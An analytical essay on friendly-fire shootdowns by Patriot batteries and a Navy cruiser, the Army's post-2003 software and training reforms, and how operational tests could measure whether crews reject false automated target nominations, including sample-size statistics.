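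Coyle was more optimistic about operators than Ding was. He told SpaceNews that operators appeared to have too much confidence in Patriot's ability to choose targets, and that they could probably have more say in the decision to fire without adding much time. He also wanted commanders to tell batteries which aircraft were likely to fly over them. That would have helped crews of any ability, because they could have had the information before a suspicious track appeared. Neither Coyle nor Ding cites an experiment that measured how long such decisions take or how often people get them right.

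The Army's air-defence command also thought experience mattered. It reported that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage the FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi missile, and recommended that the Army consider putting more senior officers in charge of Patriot batteries. The recommendation came from people who had run the air defence in the war, but the Arms Control Association's account gives no evidence that batteries with more senior officers had made fewer mistakes.

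Hawley takes a position between these views. He quotes the Army board of inquiry's call to "re-look the level of expertise" that Patriot required, and he recommends developing more effective crews. But he also recommends rethinking the automation and the operators' role, because Patriot's designers and testers had paid little attention to whether people could reasonably be expected to do the work the computer left to them.

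Hawley explains the difficulty with what the psychologist James Reason called the "Catch-22" of supervising automated systems. Designers keep a person in the system for problems the computer cannot handle. Because the computer handles everything else, the person gets little practice and then has to step in when the situation is hardest. Training can supply some of the missing practice, but it cannot guarantee that people will be reliable enough in rare cases they must resolve within seconds.

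If better training had raised the rejection rate from 50 to 90 per cent, the expected number of wrong engagements from 20 false nominations would have fallen from ten to two, which is still the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003. Better crews could therefore have prevented most wrong engagements and still not have been reliable enough to serve as the main protection for friendly aircraft.

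The Defense Science Board's proposal to give operators more control would also prevent fratricides only if operators rejected false targets, and the public summary contains no evidence about how often they would. The panel also recommended better software, displays and training, so it was not relying on added control alone. A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the panel's report confirmed that Patriot performed as designed. If that is correct, the design depended on crews to catch errors the computer was known to make, and their ability to do so was part of Patriot's performance.

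According to the British board, a working IFF would have been enough to save the Tornado, even with the same crew, training and rules. No one can make as strong a claim for better training, because an IFF reply would have removed the false nomination before the crew had to judge it. A better crew might still have prevented the loss, since several things had to go wrong and preventing any one of them might have saved the aircraft.

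The IFF argument is harder to apply to the F/A-18. Riggs reports no fault in White's equipment. If the missile track was false, a correct IFF reply would have identified the jet but might have left the separate missile symbol on the screen, and the crew could still have fired at that symbol.

Where IFF does matter, the expected number of wrong engagements is proportional to *f* × (1 − *r*), where *f* is the share of missile-like friendly aircraft that do not answer IFF and *r* is the crew's rejection rate. Halving the number of IFF failures would halve the losses, and so would raising the rejection rate from 80 to 90 per cent. The Army could have measured *f* on ordinary peacetime flights, but measuring *r* would have required a dedicated test. Repairing IFF was therefore the more certain way to prevent another loss like that of the Tornado, though it would have done little about missile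 tracks that did not come from an aircraft.

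## Did new software and retraining close the gap?

After the war the Army gave Patriot new software, planned a larger control room for its battalions and changed what it taught crews about the computer. In 2006 it tested the software and the control room with soldiers. Crews in the test again committed fratricides, though without real missiles. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of later software. His accounts show that the problem persisted after the reforms, but he gives no rejection rate for any of these tests, so we can't tell how much smaller it had become.

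### What did the Army change?

The Army developed new Patriot software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to correct many of the faults that had surfaced in Iraq. Hawley calls the fixes wide-ranging but does not list them, so it is unclear whether they included a remedy for false tracks or the tighter rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles that the British board had wanted.

The biggest change to the chain of command was a fire coordination centre inside the battalion's command post. Hawley compares it to the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser, where a team tracks what is in the air and directs the ship's fighting. If the idea worked, the new centre would take over the decision to fire from the battery's control station and the battalion's two-console control room. Hawley saw the plan as an implicit admission that "two people inside a van" could no longer do the job.

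The centre had to show that its staff understood the air situation well enough to decide more accurately than the old crews. It also had to show that they could decide in time, which was doubtful if Hawley was right that the Tornado decision took less than ten seconds.

A centre at battalion level also needs working communications. The battery that fired at the Tornado could reach its battalion only through a neighbour's radio relay, so a better-staffed centre might not have helped it. More people would not necessarily have saved the F/A-18 either, because three control posts had already agreed on the same mistake. A larger team would have needed information from a source other than Patriot radars.

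The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. Instructors now teach and encourage trainees to query the system about a track so that they can confirm or reject its classification. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right.

Such a query, like the speed check Riggs described, may expose a mislabelled aircraft but not a false track that moves like a missile.

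The Army also added more oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch. Like the Air Force's continuing control over engagements, this could protect pilots without making the crew better at recognising a false target.

### Preparing a unit for the 2006 test

The Army put PDB-6 through a limited user test, a smaller version of a full operational test. It expanded the test to include the fire coordination centre and other changes to command and control. Hawley's team from the Army Research Laboratory was the MANPRINT evaluator, responsible for judging how well soldiers could use the system. Major General Robert Lennox, who had succeeded Vane at Fort Bliss, had extended the Patriot Vigilance project partly for this purpose.

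The test unit trained from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006, first on the new equipment and then as a unit. It completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance objectives. Hawley's team thought the trainers paid more attention to completing events than to what the soldiers could do afterwards. The trainers also spent too little time on air battle operations, the main subject of the test. The team found the standards inadequate, the teaching methods unsuitable and the feedback after exercises poor.

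The Army board of inquiry and Hawley had found much the same faults in the crews' prewar training. The team had just finished a report on such problems, so it may have been quick to see them. But the unmet objectives are firmer evidence than a general opinion about teaching methods, and the team was worried about them before the test produced results.

### What happened during the test?

According to Hawley, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" in the test. The conditions he mentions are dropped tracks, incorrectly matched tracks, and lost network connections. A dropped track can be dangerous because when the radar picks up the aircraft again, the computer may treat it as a new object without its earlier identification. Incorrect matching can leave one aircraft with two tracks, only one of which is labeled "friend".

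The new software was supposed to reduce these problems, so their return counts against any claim that it had solved them. But "all-too-frequent" is Hawley's judgement, and he does not say how many fratricides there were, how many false nominations the crews saw or how many they refused. The results may have been much better than with the old software and still unacceptable to him.

The Army was also changing several things at once. Suppose the new software halved the number of false nominations, but the unfamiliar control room made the staff half as likely to stop them in time. The number of fratricides might then barely fall, even though the software had worked well. Evaluators would have needed separate results for each change to see this.

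Hawley found that the testers strongly tended to look at hardware and software first. They treated the operators' effect on performance as secondary and thought questionnaires could mostly cover it. The Army's test rules encouraged this by classing soldier performance as a "supportability" issue rather than part of system performance. The 1996 test plan, seven years before the shootdowns, had also ranked operators' effect on performance below hardware and software.

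### Hollow tests and rewritten scripts

Hawley takes the term "hollow test" from a 2000 report by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor. A hollow test meets the testing requirement but adds no knowledge about the system. He thinks a test is almost always hollow when the test players are poorly prepared.

When test planners see crews struggling, they often restrict the events or script them more tightly so that the test can continue. Hawley's team saw "a great deal" of this rescripting in 2006. In a hypothetical test with 20 events, the computer labels a friendly aircraft as a missile every time. In ten events the crew has a working data link and always rejects the label. In the other ten the link fails, and the crew wrongly fires in six. The crew therefore rejects 14 of the 20 labels, or 70 per cent. If the planners see the crew struggling in rehearsal and keep the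 link working throughout the test, the rate may rise to 100 per cent even though the soldiers and software are the same.

Planners can have good reasons to use a script. They need to repeat events under similar conditions and keep real aircraft safe. They also learn very little from a difficult scenario about whether a display is useful if the operator cannot find it. But in this example the planners have removed the communications failure, and the same kind of failure had isolated the Tornado battery.

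Hawley does not say which events the planners rewrote in 2006, so the effect on the number of fratricides is unknown. Because the planners were working around the players' weaknesses, their changes probably made the test easier. The fratricides that still occurred are therefore more worrying than the same number in an unaltered test.

### Was it the crew or the machine?

Poorly prepared players also make it hard to tell what caused a bad result. Suppose a well-trained crew using a new display would reject 90 per cent of false nominations, but a crew that had barely learned to use it would reject only half. Another display is so confusing that even a well-trained crew would reject only half. A test with poorly trained players would give 50 per cent for both displays. The Army should keep the first display and train the crews, and it should redesign the second, but it could not tell from the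 test result which one it had.

Comparisons with older equipment have a similar problem. Soldiers who know the old software well but the new software badly may perform worse with the new version, even if it is better. Evaluators might therefore reject a useful change, or approve a bad one because they blame its poor results on training.

Inadequate preparation of the players was already a familiar problem in 2006. Hawley and a co-author had reviewed a sample of operational tests in 1990 and found that it was one of the most common reasons why a test failed to answer its questions. The Defense Science Board and the congressional auditor had also criticised the Army for it.

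However, the badly trained crews in the test may have been quite typical of the soldiers who would later use PDB-6. The Army Evaluation Center, which assessed the system separately from Hawley's team, concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard at the time prepared them for. If the crews were typical, the test was a reasonable guide to what ordinary units would do with the software, though a poor guide to what expert crews could do with it.

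Other units had similar difficulties with new equipment. In a 2006 report on a set of digital command systems, the Army Test and Evaluation Command found "no indication" that units could spare the time, resources or people to train on them adequately. This makes it less likely that the Patriot test unit's difficulties were just bad luck.

Hawley wants planners to verify before a test that the participants have the skills it requires. That would make the equipment easier to judge, but if ordinary units never received the same preparation, the results would overstate how well those units would perform in combat.

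### Who had to fix the problems?

After the test, Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of PDB-6, which would give units the software with a promise to fix the remaining problems later. The formal request contained what he calls the usual assurances that all was well. It mostly left out the human-performance and training problems, though the test results clearly showed them and they resembled those the Army board had blamed for the shootdowns. Hawley does not record the decision on the request.

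Release required a "get well" plan for each equipment fault, but not for training faults. Several commands also shared responsibility for training. The Training and Doctrine Command would have had to change what the schools taught, while Forces Command and other major commands were responsible for training in units. Apparently only the Army's operations staff in Washington could order all of them to act.

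This arrangement made an unclear test result convenient. If an operator fires on a friendly aircraft because he overlooked a dropped track, a reviewer can blame the display for making the change hard to see or the operator for not looking. The programme has to produce a plan if the display is blamed, while blaming the operator leads to a memo that the receiving command does not have to answer. Hawley does not accuse anyone of blaming operators to get the software released.

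He contrasts Patriot with an automated air traffic control system that the US Federal Aviation Administration abandoned in the 1990s after spending more than $3.5 billion. Controllers were reluctant to accept it, and operational tests suggested that it might not be reliable enough. An agency can therefore act on such findings even after spending heavily. But air traffic control already had a working system to fall back on. If the Army had withheld PDB-6 until crews were ready, they would have had to keep using the Patriot software that had caused trouble in Iraq, which might have meant worse classification in the meantime.

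There was some progress on training, and the Air Defense Artillery School worked on a remedy based on the team's findings. Hawley's *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery* (2007) is a 40-page report on a trial of new simulator-based training in a Patriot battalion, the same one that Riggs, the Dallas television reporter, had accompanied in 2003. In his wider review, also from 2007, Hawley called the trial a "tentative first step" and an example of what his profession could achieve by pressing for change. The review gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether the new methods made crews better at refusing false targets.

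He also found that solutions to training problems ran into obstacles higher up, such as the habits of the air defence branch, separate budgets and the policies of different commands. A simulator could help a single battalion without changing how long its soldiers trained or how soon they moved to another job.

### What had changed by 2017?

In 2007 Hawley wrote that a revision of training was coming, with more deliberate practice and active thinking and fewer crew drills. Ten years later, he reported that the Army had mostly added to or modified its old courses and had not adopted the new approaches he and others had recommended. Courses and unit training were not much longer than before, and operators still moved on before they became really proficient.

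Frequent moves limit what even a good course can achieve. Suppose an operator needs three years of practice to judge unusual tracks well but stays at the console for only two. Better teaching may help him learn faster, but most of the crew will still not be experts. Hawley gives no average length of service, so the size of this problem is uncertain.

Incidents like those of 2003 continued in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades. Hawley writes that they were especially likely when events went "off-script" and operators faced situations they had not seen or explicitly trained for. This fits his account of the 2006 test, in which planners used scripts to work around the players' weaknesses. It also suggests that training on the 2003 incidents has limits, because a crew may learn to distrust an anti-radiation missile symbol that appears near a friendly air base and still believe a different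 wrong label elsewhere.

Hawley does not name these later tests or count the incidents, so it is unclear from his account whether the incidents became rarer between 2006 and 2017, or whether they came from bad nominations, bad decisions or both. He was also judging the Army's response to his own recommendations.

He does not mention the fire coordination centre in 2017 either. In CSIS's description of today's Patriot, the tactical control officer in the battery still approves targets. The centre apparently did not replace the two people in the van everywhere, although some battalions may have used it or something like it to supervise them.

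### The F/A-18 that USS Gettysburg shot down in 2024

The basic idea for the fire coordination centre came from Navy cruisers. In December 2024 one of those cruisers, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 while protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against Houthi forces from Yemen. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had identified the jet, which was returning to the carrier, as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Both airmen ejected before the ship's missile reached the jet. A second missile passed just behind another F/A-18.

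The Navy published its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

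The summary leaves out the equipment faults, which the full investigation describes at length. The cruiser's IFF system had failed intermittently in several ways, and Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had repeatedly gone down. TWZ reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF system was not working. If the system could not show replies from friendly aircraft, the lack of a reply could not help them tell a friendly jet from a missile.

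Other sources of information were also weak that night. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar plane overhead had radar problems. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship fired on two jets that its tactical picture labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

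Even so, in a passage that Task & Purpose quotes, investigators wrote that sailors across the carrier group had the information and the time to prevent the incident. They found that the sailors had failed to give forceful backup "as expected, trained on, and certified". This is an official finding that people did not do in combat what they had been certified to do. It is closer to direct evidence of a gap than anything in the public record on Patriot, although it concerns another service and a single night.

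The finding calls for some caution, because information held somewhere in a carrier group may not reach the officer who has to decide. The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given the "totality of information available" to him, but they also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain awareness of it. Hawley's criticism that the Army board showed hindsight bias could also apply here. Parts of the investigation's conclusions remain secret, which makes it harder to check what the captain could have known in time.

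The carrier group's battle watch captain also did not order a ceasefire or halt the engagement for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Air Force Times, even though someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The cruiser had targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

It is less certain that the crew failed to reject a false label proposed by the computer. The press accounts say that the ship identified the jets as missiles, but not whether the computer proposed that label or a sailor assigned it. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators also blamed over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That resembles the explanation for the Patriot shootdowns, but the crew may have relied too much on the IFF and data-link displays rather than on an automatic classification.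 A person did decide to fire, and this did not prevent the error.

The Gettysburg had the larger team and combat information centre that the Army had wanted to imitate. Its failure shows that a larger team can still fail when its equipment gives it misleading information and it has rarely worked with the units around it. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The failure does not prove that the Army's idea was wrong, however. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and the public accounts do not include the number of friendly aircraft that the ships' crews had correctly left alone.

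Navy officials told reporters that they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and that the IFF problem affected other warships too. They also announced 15 initiatives in combat training. TWZ quotes no results from these, so it is too early to say whether crews now detect such errors more often. The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025.

The Truman lost two more F/A-18s in 2025, but U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributes neither loss to friendly fire. One rolled out of the hangar after its brakes failed while the ship was making an evasive manoeuvre, and the other went into the sea when an arresting wire failed.

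### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait in 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the American war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the jets by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

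The statement did not specify which weapon the "air defences" used, though the term suggests ground-based missiles. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Central Command declined to comment. Because the sources were anonymous and the investigation was still open, their account does not establish the cause.

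Scanlon (2026), in *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged*, reported in May that a congressional count for the war had reached 42 aircraft, 25 of them drones. In September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, cited Congressional Research Service data that list the three F-15Es as destroyed by friendly fire. This agrees with Central Command's first statement but does not explain why anyone mistook the jets for enemies.

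The three losses should not count as evidence about how well missile crews reject false targets until investigators publish who shot the aircraft down. If a ground battery did, investigators would also need to establish what its computer displayed and whether its crew had to approve each shot. If a fighter pilot did, the comparison with a Patriot crew would be much weaker, because he may have had a radar picture, a voice link to controllers and perhaps a view of the aircraft.

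## How could a test measure a crew's ability to reject false targets?

We can't calculate what share of false nominations Patriot crews rejected in 2003, because nobody knows how many they saw. In a test, the testers insert the false nominations themselves, so they only have to count how many the crews reject. That count is useful only if the false nominations and the test conditions are similar enough to war, which is hard to achieve.

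Testers of systems other than Patriot have also looked mainly at hardware and software. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) criticises testing in general for concentrating on the technical product and neglecting how it works with its operators. *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), a report from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, describes a 2021 workshop on operational tests of AI. The participants thought the greatest challenge was a lack of attention to the human element.

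The Pentagon has begun to ask for tests of this ability. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and its list of things to evaluate includes the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". The manual sets no pass mark or minimum number of trials. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook also excludes the automation of tasks in human-operated systems, so it only partly fits a Patriot crew. The failures of 2003 help show what a test for Patriot crews should include.

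### Scoring what the crew did

Questionnaires miss errors that operators never noticed, so testers need a timed log of every console action and voice call, and a record of what the computer showed. Because the testers wrote the scenario, they know which targets were false and can use these records to check the crew's decisions.

Testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a rejection. Holding fire in confirm mode until the computer relabels the track should count, since this would probably have saved the Tornado. In veto mode, doing nothing should count as accepting the target.

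The F/A-18 case is a good reason to score results instead of intentions. In Hawley's account, the tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready" without meaning to fire, so he could truthfully have told an evaluator that he had not decided to engage. A test should still score his order as an acceptance, because it caused a launch that nobody aborted.

In veto mode, a crew that recognises a false target only after the Patriot missile has hit an aircraft has not rejected it. In confirm mode, a crew can appear to reject false targets when it is only slow. A crew that takes 40 seconds over every nomination will refuse every false target that disappears within that time, but it will also fail to stop any real missile that arrives in 20 seconds. Testers therefore need to include real missiles with realistic deadlines. The Department of Defense manual lists response time, but defines it as how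 quickly the system responds to its user or to other inputs, so testers would have to add a measure of the time the crew takes.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment that scored decisions of this kind by 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. (Lauren Kahn also co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and Aegis.) Each cadet had to classify ten pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy, with either seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and did the same task in 2022.

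In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so nobody could make this error. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures rose to 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. A weapons test needs the error rate among trials with wrong advice, because testers could otherwise halve the apparent rate by adding more real targets.

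The experiment also shows why testers should score the final decision. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. They therefore did not count the error when someone had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy and then received advice that agreed. That is reasonable in a study of how advice changes minds, but a Patriot test should count such errors because a crew that has its own reasons for thinking a jet is a missile will still shoot it down.

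The same definition probably distorts the study's other main result, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there were about 524 easier rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to count rounds in which a cadet was right from the start, received advice that agreed, and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Testers need to count refusals of correct nominations, but they should count these from final decisions as well.

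### False nominations the crew does not expect

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on "unbriefed surprises", and a test needs them even more. Crews can learn to recognise a scenario after a few runs, and someone who remembers that the third apparent missile is a Tornado does not have to judge what it is. For software, the Department of Defense manual requires a set of test data that the developers never see, which should allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. Testers could similarly withhold a set of scenarios from the crews and their trainers.

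The test set should contain both misclassified tracks and false tracks. If it contained only misclassified jets, crews could get a perfect score with a habit, such as checking a track's speed, that might not help them reject false tracks.

Testers can find some of these cases by computer. The Department of Defense guidebook describes software that searches a simulation for places where a system's output changes quickly. For Patriot, the software could vary a simulated jet's speed, height and angle of descent until the label changed from aircraft to anti-radiation missile. Testers would then give crews flight paths just beyond the point where the label changed. This search would probably have found descents like the Tornado's if the simulator had used Patriot's real classification rules.

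False tracks are harder to invent, as the Raytheon trainer in Kuwait found. Field recordings would be the best source of them, but a battery can supply recordings only if its data recorders work.

### Traffic, broken links and deadlines

The live aircraft planned for the 1996 test were mostly hostile, while in Iraq friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Testers cannot reproduce the wartime ratio, but they can fill the screen with mostly friendly traffic. The crew then has to track many aircraft it must not fire on, as it would in war, and the testers can see whether this makes the crew overlook a wrong label.

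Tests should also include equipment failures. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to its battalion and received no IFF reply from the aircraft, so some trials should have no data link, some should have friendly aircraft that do not reply to IFF, and some should have both faults. Testers need to report the results for each condition separately. If crews reject 98 per cent of false nominations with a working link and 60 per cent without one, an average of 79 per cent would hide how much worse they do without the link.

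In the F/A-18 case, the crews of two batteries and a battalion control room persuaded one another that the same false track was a real missile. A test of a single crew cannot reproduce this, and a crew that rejects false targets when working alone may accept one when a neighbouring battery reports the same missile. The test therefore has to include at least two batteries and the control room above them, and in some trials both batteries should be shown the same false track.

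Testers should base the deadlines on the geometry of a real attack. For a case like the Tornado, they could use both disputed decision times. If crews reject most false nominations in a minute but few in ten seconds, more training may help less than earlier warning or a rule that gives them longer to decide.

### Which crews should take part?

The test should use ordinary crews, with the same training and turnover as other units. If the Army had tested hand-picked experts, it would have learned little about the inexperienced people it often put at the Patriot consoles.

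Hawley wants planners to verify before a test that players have the skills it requires, and he refers to his article *Training and testing: A complex and uneasy relationship* on preparing them. Checking skills conflicts with using ordinary crews only if the testers exclude the weak ones. They can instead measure every crew's skill a few days beforehand, keep all the crews in the test, and use the scores to interpret the results.

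Suppose testers divide the crews into skilled and ordinary groups, and have half of each group use the old software and half the new. Ordinary crews reject 60 per cent of false nominations with either version. Skilled crews reject 65 per cent with the old software and 90 per cent with the new. The new software evidently helps crews who know how to use it, so the Army should improve training. If skilled crews instead reject only about 60 per cent with the new software, more training of the same kind probably won't help, and the Army should look at the display or the information crews receive.

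The skill test has to measure skills that help crews reject false targets. The West Point experiment began with five practice rounds, in which the cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent. A person's practice score did not significantly predict whether they would later follow wrong advice. This is weak evidence, because five rounds are a crude measure, but it is a reason not to assume that a crew with good drill scores will be good at rejecting the computer's false targets. A more useful skill test for Patriot might ask crews to keep track of friendly flights, look up a target's speed and explain what a missing IFF reply means, since these tasks would not reveal which false nominations were coming.

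### How many trials are enough?

The acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of false nominations that crews accept, so the rejection rate is 1 − *a*. If the trials are independent, the chance that crews accept no false nominations in *n* trials is (1 − *a*)^*n*. When they accept none, the 95 per cent upper bound on *a* is the value that would give this result a 5 per cent chance, which testers find by solving (1 − *a*)^*n* = 0.05. When *n* is large, the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

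A perfect score in 20 trials is compatible with a crew accepting up to 14 per cent of false targets. The table gives the number of trials that testers need to support stronger claims.

| Claim about the acceptance rate | Trials needed if crews accept none | Trials needed if crews accept one |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | 59 | 93 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 |

Allowing a crew to accept one false target requires more trials but is fairer to good crews. A crew with a true acceptance rate of 1 per cent has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without an error. With 93 trials and one error allowed, its chance of passing rises to 76 per cent.

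Testers have to set the number of trials and the number of acceptances allowed before they start. If they plan 59 trials, see one acceptance and then extend the test to 93, crews get a second chance to pass. Crews that really accept 5 per cent of false nominations would then pass about 7.5 per cent of the time, above the intended limit of 5 per cent.

The bound should be lower if the computer is wrong more often. If it makes 200 false nominations in a campaign, crews that accept 5 per cent of them will make ten wrongful engagements on average, and crews that accept 1 per cent will make two.

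Testers need a separate set of trials to measure how often crews wrongly refuse to engage real missiles. To support the claim that this happens at most 5 per cent of the time, they need another 59 trials without such an error.

### Why do repeated trials with the same crew count for less?

The figures in the table hold only if trials are independent, and trials with the same crew are not. An operator who believes that Patriot never confuses aircraft with missiles will probably make the same mistake repeatedly. After seeing a crew make several decisions, testers learn less from its next decision than they would from a new crew's first.

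Statisticians express this similarity as a within-crew correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a crew's result in one trial does not help predict its result in another, and 1 if each crew gets the same result in all its trials. With *m* trials per crew, testers divide the total number of trials by the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, to estimate how many independent trials would give as much information.

Suppose 20 crews each do 15 trials, and the correlation between trials by the same crew (ρ) is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8, so the 300 trials carry about as much information as 79 independent ones. If no crew accepts a false nomination, the upper bound on the false-acceptance rate is about 3.8 per cent, compared with the 1 per cent that testers would claim if they ignored the correlation.

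Running more trials with the same 20 crews would not solve this. As the number of trials per crew grows, the effective sample approaches 20/0.2 = 100, so the bound cannot fall much below 3 per cent. Adding crews is much more effective. If 60 crews do five trials each, the total is still 300 trials, but the design effect is only 1.8 and the bound is 1.8 per cent. To reach 1 per cent with 15 trials per crew, the Army would need about 76 crews. The 1996 test plan had nine battery crews in the simulator. With the same correlation, they could not support a bound below about 6.7 per cent, however many scenarios they completed.

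The correlation of 0.2 is only an example. In the test with 20 crews, a correlation of 0.05 would give a bound of 1.7 per cent, and a correlation of 0.5 would give 8 per cent. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test in which nobody makes an error, because all the crews have the same results. They would need pilot trials hard enough that crews accept some false targets, or they would have to assume a high correlation to be safe.

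### What would a perfect score leave unknown?

Even a very large sample is evidence only about the conditions tested. The Department of Defense guidebook says that, for autonomous systems, repeating identical conditions provides some data on how much results vary but does not show what happens in other conditions. A thousand trials with mislabelled jets and working data links would provide almost no evidence about false tracks seen by an isolated battery.

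The number of trials grows quickly when a test covers every combination of conditions. For example, a test might vary five conditions with two versions each: a misclassified or a false track, a working or a broken link, friendly aircraft that answer IFF or do not, a short or a long deadline, and a second battery that reports the same missile or does not. These make 32 combinations, so at 59 trials each, the test would need 1,888 trials.

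If testers instead spread 299 trials over the 32 combinations, each would get about nine. A perfect score would support an average acceptance rate of at most 1 per cent, but nine perfect trials in any single combination are consistent with a rate of up to 28 per cent. Crews could accept false targets at that rate in one combination and never in the other 31, and their average would still be below 1 per cent. In war, that one combination might be common, for example because a unit's communications equipment is still on a ship.

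Testers can run fewer trials if they assume that each condition has its own separate effect. They can then use trials with only a broken data link or only a failed IFF to estimate how crews would perform with both. This assumption is risky because a crew may do well without either the data link or an aircraft's IFF reply, but badly without both. The crew that shot down the Tornado had neither. Testers should test such combinations directly, even if they have to leave out some that seem less dangerous.

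A test can't include conditions that nobody has thought of. The false tracks in Kuwait were new to the soldiers there, and testers a year earlier might have left them out of even an excellent exercise.

A simulator also cannot make a crew fear for its life, as the crew that fired at the Tornado may have. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that test methods rely on people responding predictably, which they may not do under stress. Fear might make crews fire sooner than they did in the test, but there is no public measurement of how much sooner. CNAS, a Washington think tank, notes (2025) that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. A rejection rate from soldiers at real consoles is closer to operations than a score for the software alone, but it is still an estimate made in safer conditions than combat.

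### Is such a test practical?

Live tests could never supply this many trials. *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, from the Pentagon's test office, reports five Patriot flight tests in fiscal year 2005. A simulator connected to real Patriot equipment makes the task manageable. If testers hide one false nomination in each two-hour session, 300 trials take 600 hours, or 30 hours for each of 20 crews. Two simulators running eight hours a day would finish in 38 days. The test office wanted the Army to field one or two more of these simulators as soon as possible. It expected them to be useful for training and for checking software fixes too, so the test would not have to bear their whole cost.

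Testing has expenses beyond simulator time. The Department of Defense guidebook mentions specialised staff and significant investment in checking the measures themselves, and taking dozens of crews away from their units may be harder than paying for the equipment. But testing late can also be expensive. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes early testing of how people and machines work together as critical to avoiding costly rework. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, argue that testing should involve users throughout a system's life. That would spread the trials over several years, whereas Hawley observes that an operational test is often "a one-shot affair". But testers could not simply combine results from different years if the software had changed in between.

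An army with a small test budget can still make a modest claim. If 59 different crews each face one false nomination and all reject it, the army can say with 95 per cent confidence that crews would accept at most 5 per cent of such nominations. Testing each crew only once avoids the information lost when the same crews are tested repeatedly.

A more serious objection is that frequent false targets change how crews behave. In the West Point experiment, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right. An operator who notices that half of the computer's targets are false will start to doubt all of them, and his rejection rate will be higher than with a computer that is usually right. In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

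Testers can partly deal with this by looking separately at the first false nomination each crew meets. If crews accept 30 per cent of these but only 5 per cent of later ones, the later trials mostly show how an alerted crew behaves. However, 20 crews provide only 20 first encounters, and even if the crews reject all 20 false nominations, the upper bound on the acceptance rate is still 14 per cent. Testers therefore have to choose between realistic surprise and a large sample, unless they can get many more crews.

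Frequent false targets can be realistic, as Echo Battery's weeks of false tracks show. The Army would want to know how crews behave both when false targets are rare and when they are common, because crews used to false alarms might also start to ignore real missiles.

Crews usually know when they are being tested, and may be more careful because an evaluator is watching. Testers could hide some false targets in routine simulator training and compare the results with those of the announced test. Testers should not put false targets on the screens of a battery on live duty, where a crew might fire a real missile at one or dismiss a real attack as part of the exercise.

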